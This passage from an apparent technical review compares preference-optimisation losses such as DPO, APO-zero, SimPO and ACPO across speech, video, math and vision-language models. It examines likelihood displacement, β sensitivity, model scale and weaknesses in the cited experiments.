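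When Vu and colleagues trained GPT-SoVITS with APO-zero, using recordings as the preferred speech, the recordings became more likely but the error rate rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. The original recordings had an error rate of 3.40%, so they were far more intelligible than the model's own speech. APO-zero would therefore have been the right choice under the rule for selecting an APO variant. On a second test set, APO-zero lowered the error rate from 4.27% to 3.83%, while DPO raised it to 5.25%.

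Vu and colleagues also tried a more gradual transition to the expert speech. For the first half of training, each preferred response began with expert speech and continued with the model's own. For the second half, they used full expert speech and regenerated the dispreferred responses. For CosyVoice with recordings, the gradual transition reduced DPO's error rate from 4.59% to 4.26%. With synthetic speech, it raised the rate from 3.27% to 4.27%. APO-zero was less sensitive to the change, and its error rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points in both cases.

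The corresponding results for GPT-SoVITS with recordings are doubtful. On LibriTTS, the models trained with each of the four losses matched the untrained model's speaker similarity and predicted audio quality to three decimal places, and their error rates were within 0.01 points of its own. But the models' likelihoods had changed, and their results differed on the other test set, so the researchers may have scored the wrong audio.

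The experiments did not repeat any training runs, so small gaps, such as the 0.05 points between DPO and APO-zero for CosyVoice with synthetic speech, are not meaningful. The experiments also left out APO-down, which might have suited cases where the preferred speech was no better than the model's own.

Data also mattered more than the loss in a study of models that answer questions about videos. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LEANPO*, found that likelihoods fell more steeply when they trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B with DPO than when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on text. The two runs differed in both data and model.

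They then compared three sources of preferred responses: an existing preference dataset, the reference answers supplied with the training videos, and the model's own answers. To improve the model's own answers, they gave it the reference answer as a hint and asked it to revise its first attempt. Video-MME tests video understanding with multiple-choice questions, and DREAM-1K measures the accuracy and completeness of video descriptions.

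| Preferred responses | Loss | Video-MME | DREAM-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 38.8 | 23.3 |
| Existing dataset | DPO | 41.4 | 19.0 |
| Reference answers | DPO | 38.7 | 25.8 |
| Model's own, with hint | DPO | 42.4 | 26.3 |
| Model's own, with hint | SimPO | 42.6 | 26.1 |
| Model's own, with hint | LeanPO | 43.6 | 26.5 |

On Video-MME, changing the data moved DPO's score by up to 3.7 points, while the three losses differed by only 1.2 points on the same data. The researchers considered the reference answers trustworthy, but the model assigned them a lower average likelihood than any other kind of answer tested. DPO on these answers left the Video-MME score almost unchanged, whereas supervised training on them raised it to 40.5. This resembles the Stronger Preferred result for Llama-3-8B, where good answers helped when the model was trained to imitate them but not when they were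 used as one side of a preference pair.

LeanPO scores each response by its average log probability under the trained model, without a reference policy, and compares the two scores. It is not an anchored objective, so its results are evidence about data and displacement in video models, but not about anchoring.

### Sensitivity to β

Vu and colleagues compared β values of 0.1 and 0.01 for CosyVoice trained on recordings. They also tested weighted preference optimisation (WPO), which is DPO with more weight on pairs to which the current model assigns higher probability.

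| Loss | Word error rate, β = 0.1 | Word error rate, β = 0.01 | Change in preferred log probability per token, β = 0.1 | Change in preferred log probability per token, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59% | 29.78% | −0.35 | −3.47 |
| WPO | 4.81% | 25.57% | −0.30 | −3.47 |
| APO-zero | 3.73% | 3.77% | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| NCA | 3.76% | 3.67% | +0.03 | +0.06 |

After DPO training with β = 0.01, the recogniser got nearly a third of the words wrong, and the error rate reached 63% on the second test set. Models trained with APO-zero and NCA had slightly lower error rates than the untrained model.

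At the smaller β, APO-zero reduced the log probability of the model's original speech by 9.2 per token, more than WPO's 8.4, so the difference is not simply that anchored losses left that speech alone. But APO-zero and NCA made the preferred recordings more likely on average. This fits their gradient weights, which let them keep raising the probability of the preferred response after the gradient that lowers the dispreferred one has become small.

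This is the clearest evidence that anchoring can make training more robust, but it comes from one model and one dataset. The researchers did not test β above 0.1, and a larger value might have reduced DPO's disadvantage. They also weighted each pair according to how likely its preferred speech was under the model. In a separate check, removing this weighting lowered DPO's error rate only from 4.3% to 4.1% and left APO-zero's at 3.6%, so the weighting probably does not explain the large gap.

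APO-zero can be sensitive to β. While developing SmolLM3, Hugging Face tested values from 0.01 to 0.99 with this loss and found that 0.1 worked best both with and without extended reasoning. Smaller values made the model worse than it had been after supervised fine-tuning.

The SmolLM3 developers say that a lower β keeps the model closer to the reference policy, but a lower β usually has the opposite effect in the loss. Their results fit the usual interpretation, in which small values gave the model more freedom to move away from a good starting point. They recommend trying values between 0.01 and 0.5, and warn that higher values may erase abilities that their tests did not measure. This warning also appears to rest on the reversed interpretation.

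### Model scale

Rankings from a small model may not hold for a larger one. In the core part of the mathematics study, Li trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with supervised fine-tuning and four preference losses. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K. The last column uses a more lenient check that can find answers that are not in the required format.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
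|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | not reported |
| Supervised | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not tested | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO was the worst method on the three smaller models and the best on the 7B model. Supervised training went from best at 1.5B to worst at 7B. Li attributes this reversal mainly to scale.

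However, much of the reversal comes from answer format. With the lenient check, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7B and DPO leads. Formatting also explains the low scores at 3B, where the untrained model's accuracy is 10.7% with the strict check and 62.9% with the lenient one.

The 7B runs trained only small adapter matrices, whereas the runs in the table for smaller models trained all the parameters. Li found little difference between the two approaches at 3B, but no 7B run trained all the parameters. The reruns with working seeds covered only the 1.5B and 3B models, so the 7B ranking is effectively based on one run per method.

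KTO was the only loss in the core comparison that anchors each response's score, as APO, DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO were not included. KTO was 2.1 points ahead of DPO at 1.5B but 3.6 points behind at 7B. These results don't show how the other anchored losses would rank on a larger model, and their order at 1.5B is a poor guide.

At 0.5B parameters, Yao and colleagues found no meaningful difference between DPO and APO-zero. The hinge version of APO-zero did best, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 36.0% compared with 34.0% for original APO-zero, or 17.1% and 15.7% with length control. Both gains are small enough to be noise, and even if real, they would not be good evidence for anchoring because the hinge rarely took effect in these runs. A smoother version of the hinge won 34.1%, but its length-controlled rate of 12.7% was below the untrained model's 16.4%.

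### Other tasks

The choice of loss can matter much more on the training task than on other tasks. Li trained 1.5B models on GSM8K problems with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO, SimPO and a reinforcement learning method, then tested them on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Their MATH scores ranged from 26.5% to 27.0%, while their GSM8K scores differed by more than 19 points. On three tests of science and common-sense reasoning, the averages for these methods and IPO were within 0.5 points of each other. The large differences on GSM8K may therefore have reflected how well the models learned its answer format more than how well they reasoned.

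In vision-language models, the concern is that displacement lowers the probability of words that describe the image correctly. A response and its flawed counterpart often name many of the same objects, so pushing down the flawed one can also affect the correct words. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, tried to prevent this with an adaptive version of DPO-Shift:

$$L_{\mathrm{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y^{+}) - \alpha\, s(y^{-})\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{s(y^{+}) - \delta\,(|y^{+}| + |y^{-}|)}{s(y^{-})}$$

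Here δ is 0.1, so the target margin grows with the combined length of the responses. The method keeps α between 0.3 and 0.95 and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The preferred response therefore gets 1.05 to 3.3 times the weight of the dispreferred one. DPO-Shift uses a fixed factor, set to 0.95 in this comparison.

The adaptation works differently for short and long responses. When the dispreferred response has already become less likely than under the reference, the factor α starts to fall only once the margin passes the target. For two 10-token answers, the target is 2, and a pair at that margin still has about a quarter of its initial weight in training. For two 100-token answers, the target is 20, and the gradient has practically vanished by that point. When the dispreferred response is more likely than under the reference, α usually stays at its minimum of 0.3, and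 the loss pushes that response down only weakly. This may explain why ACPO raised preferred responses much more than DPO-Shift did.

Huang and colleagues trained two InternVL3 models on about 320,000 private preference pairs. The table shows scores on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image.

| Training | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.80 | 88.48 |
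| DPO | 86.85 | 86.89 |
| IPO | 85.57 | 88.71 |
| DPO-Shift | 86.87 | 89.00 |
| ACPO | 89.32 | 89.22 |

DPO made both models worse on this test, while ACPO made them slightly better than before training. ACPO also did better on instruction following, where the 14B model scored 0.570 with ACPO, 0.500 with DPO and 0.480 before training. On POPE, DPO-Shift was no better than DPO for the 8B model but almost matched ACPO for the 14B model, even though it raised the preferred responses' scores only about half as much as ACPO did. The larger rise in likelihood under ACPO therefore brought the 14B model little extra accuracy.

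The score curves do not show that ACPO worked by preventing displacement. DPO's average score for preferred responses fell from an early peak but ended at about +2, compared with about +10 for ACPO. Because that final score was positive, DPO did not displace the preferred responses on average, but it still lowered the POPE score.

Huang and colleagues did not compare ACPO with APO, DPO-Positive or a retention term. They used Gemini to judge the models' answers and instructed it to reward similarity to the dataset's preferred response. That favours a method that keeps those responses likely, whether or not its answers are better.

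*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* describes a related method that does less to lower the probability of dispreferred responses that have already become unlikely. It multiplies the dispreferred log-ratio by a weight that approaches zero as the response's average log probability falls. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is much larger than the other models compared here, the method averaged 74.6 over five runs on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. Over the same number of runs, DPO averaged 71.1, supervised fine-tuning 71.8 and the original model 70.2.

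The new method also adds a special stage of supervised training before preference training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the loss. This stage includes a penalty meant to keep bad responses from becoming too unlikely, but as written it does the opposite, because it takes effect when they are too likely. Based on their ablations, the researchers attribute most of the improvement to the weight on dispreferred responses, not to this stage.

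### Use in released models

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, released in July 2025, with the anchored loss APO-zero on 169,000 preference pairs.

The released model's benchmark scores do not measure the effect of APO alone. After preference training, Hugging Face averaged several APO checkpoints and merged the result with an earlier checkpoint, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The developers did this to recover performance on long documents, which had declined during post-training. They traced the decline mainly to an earlier stage of reasoning training, but noted that the APO data was also limited to 24,000 tokens per example.

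Data size had less effect than the learning rate. Performance was broadly stable when Hugging Face tried between 2,000 and 340,000 preference pairs, though extended reasoning declined somewhat above 100,000. For extended reasoning, learning rates above about a tenth of the supervised fine-tuning rate made the model worse. A developer who changes the loss without retuning the learning rate could therefore blame the loss for poor results caused by the learning rate.

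Huang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company SenseTime, say they first tested ACPO on proprietary models during internal development. They do not say whether any released product uses it.
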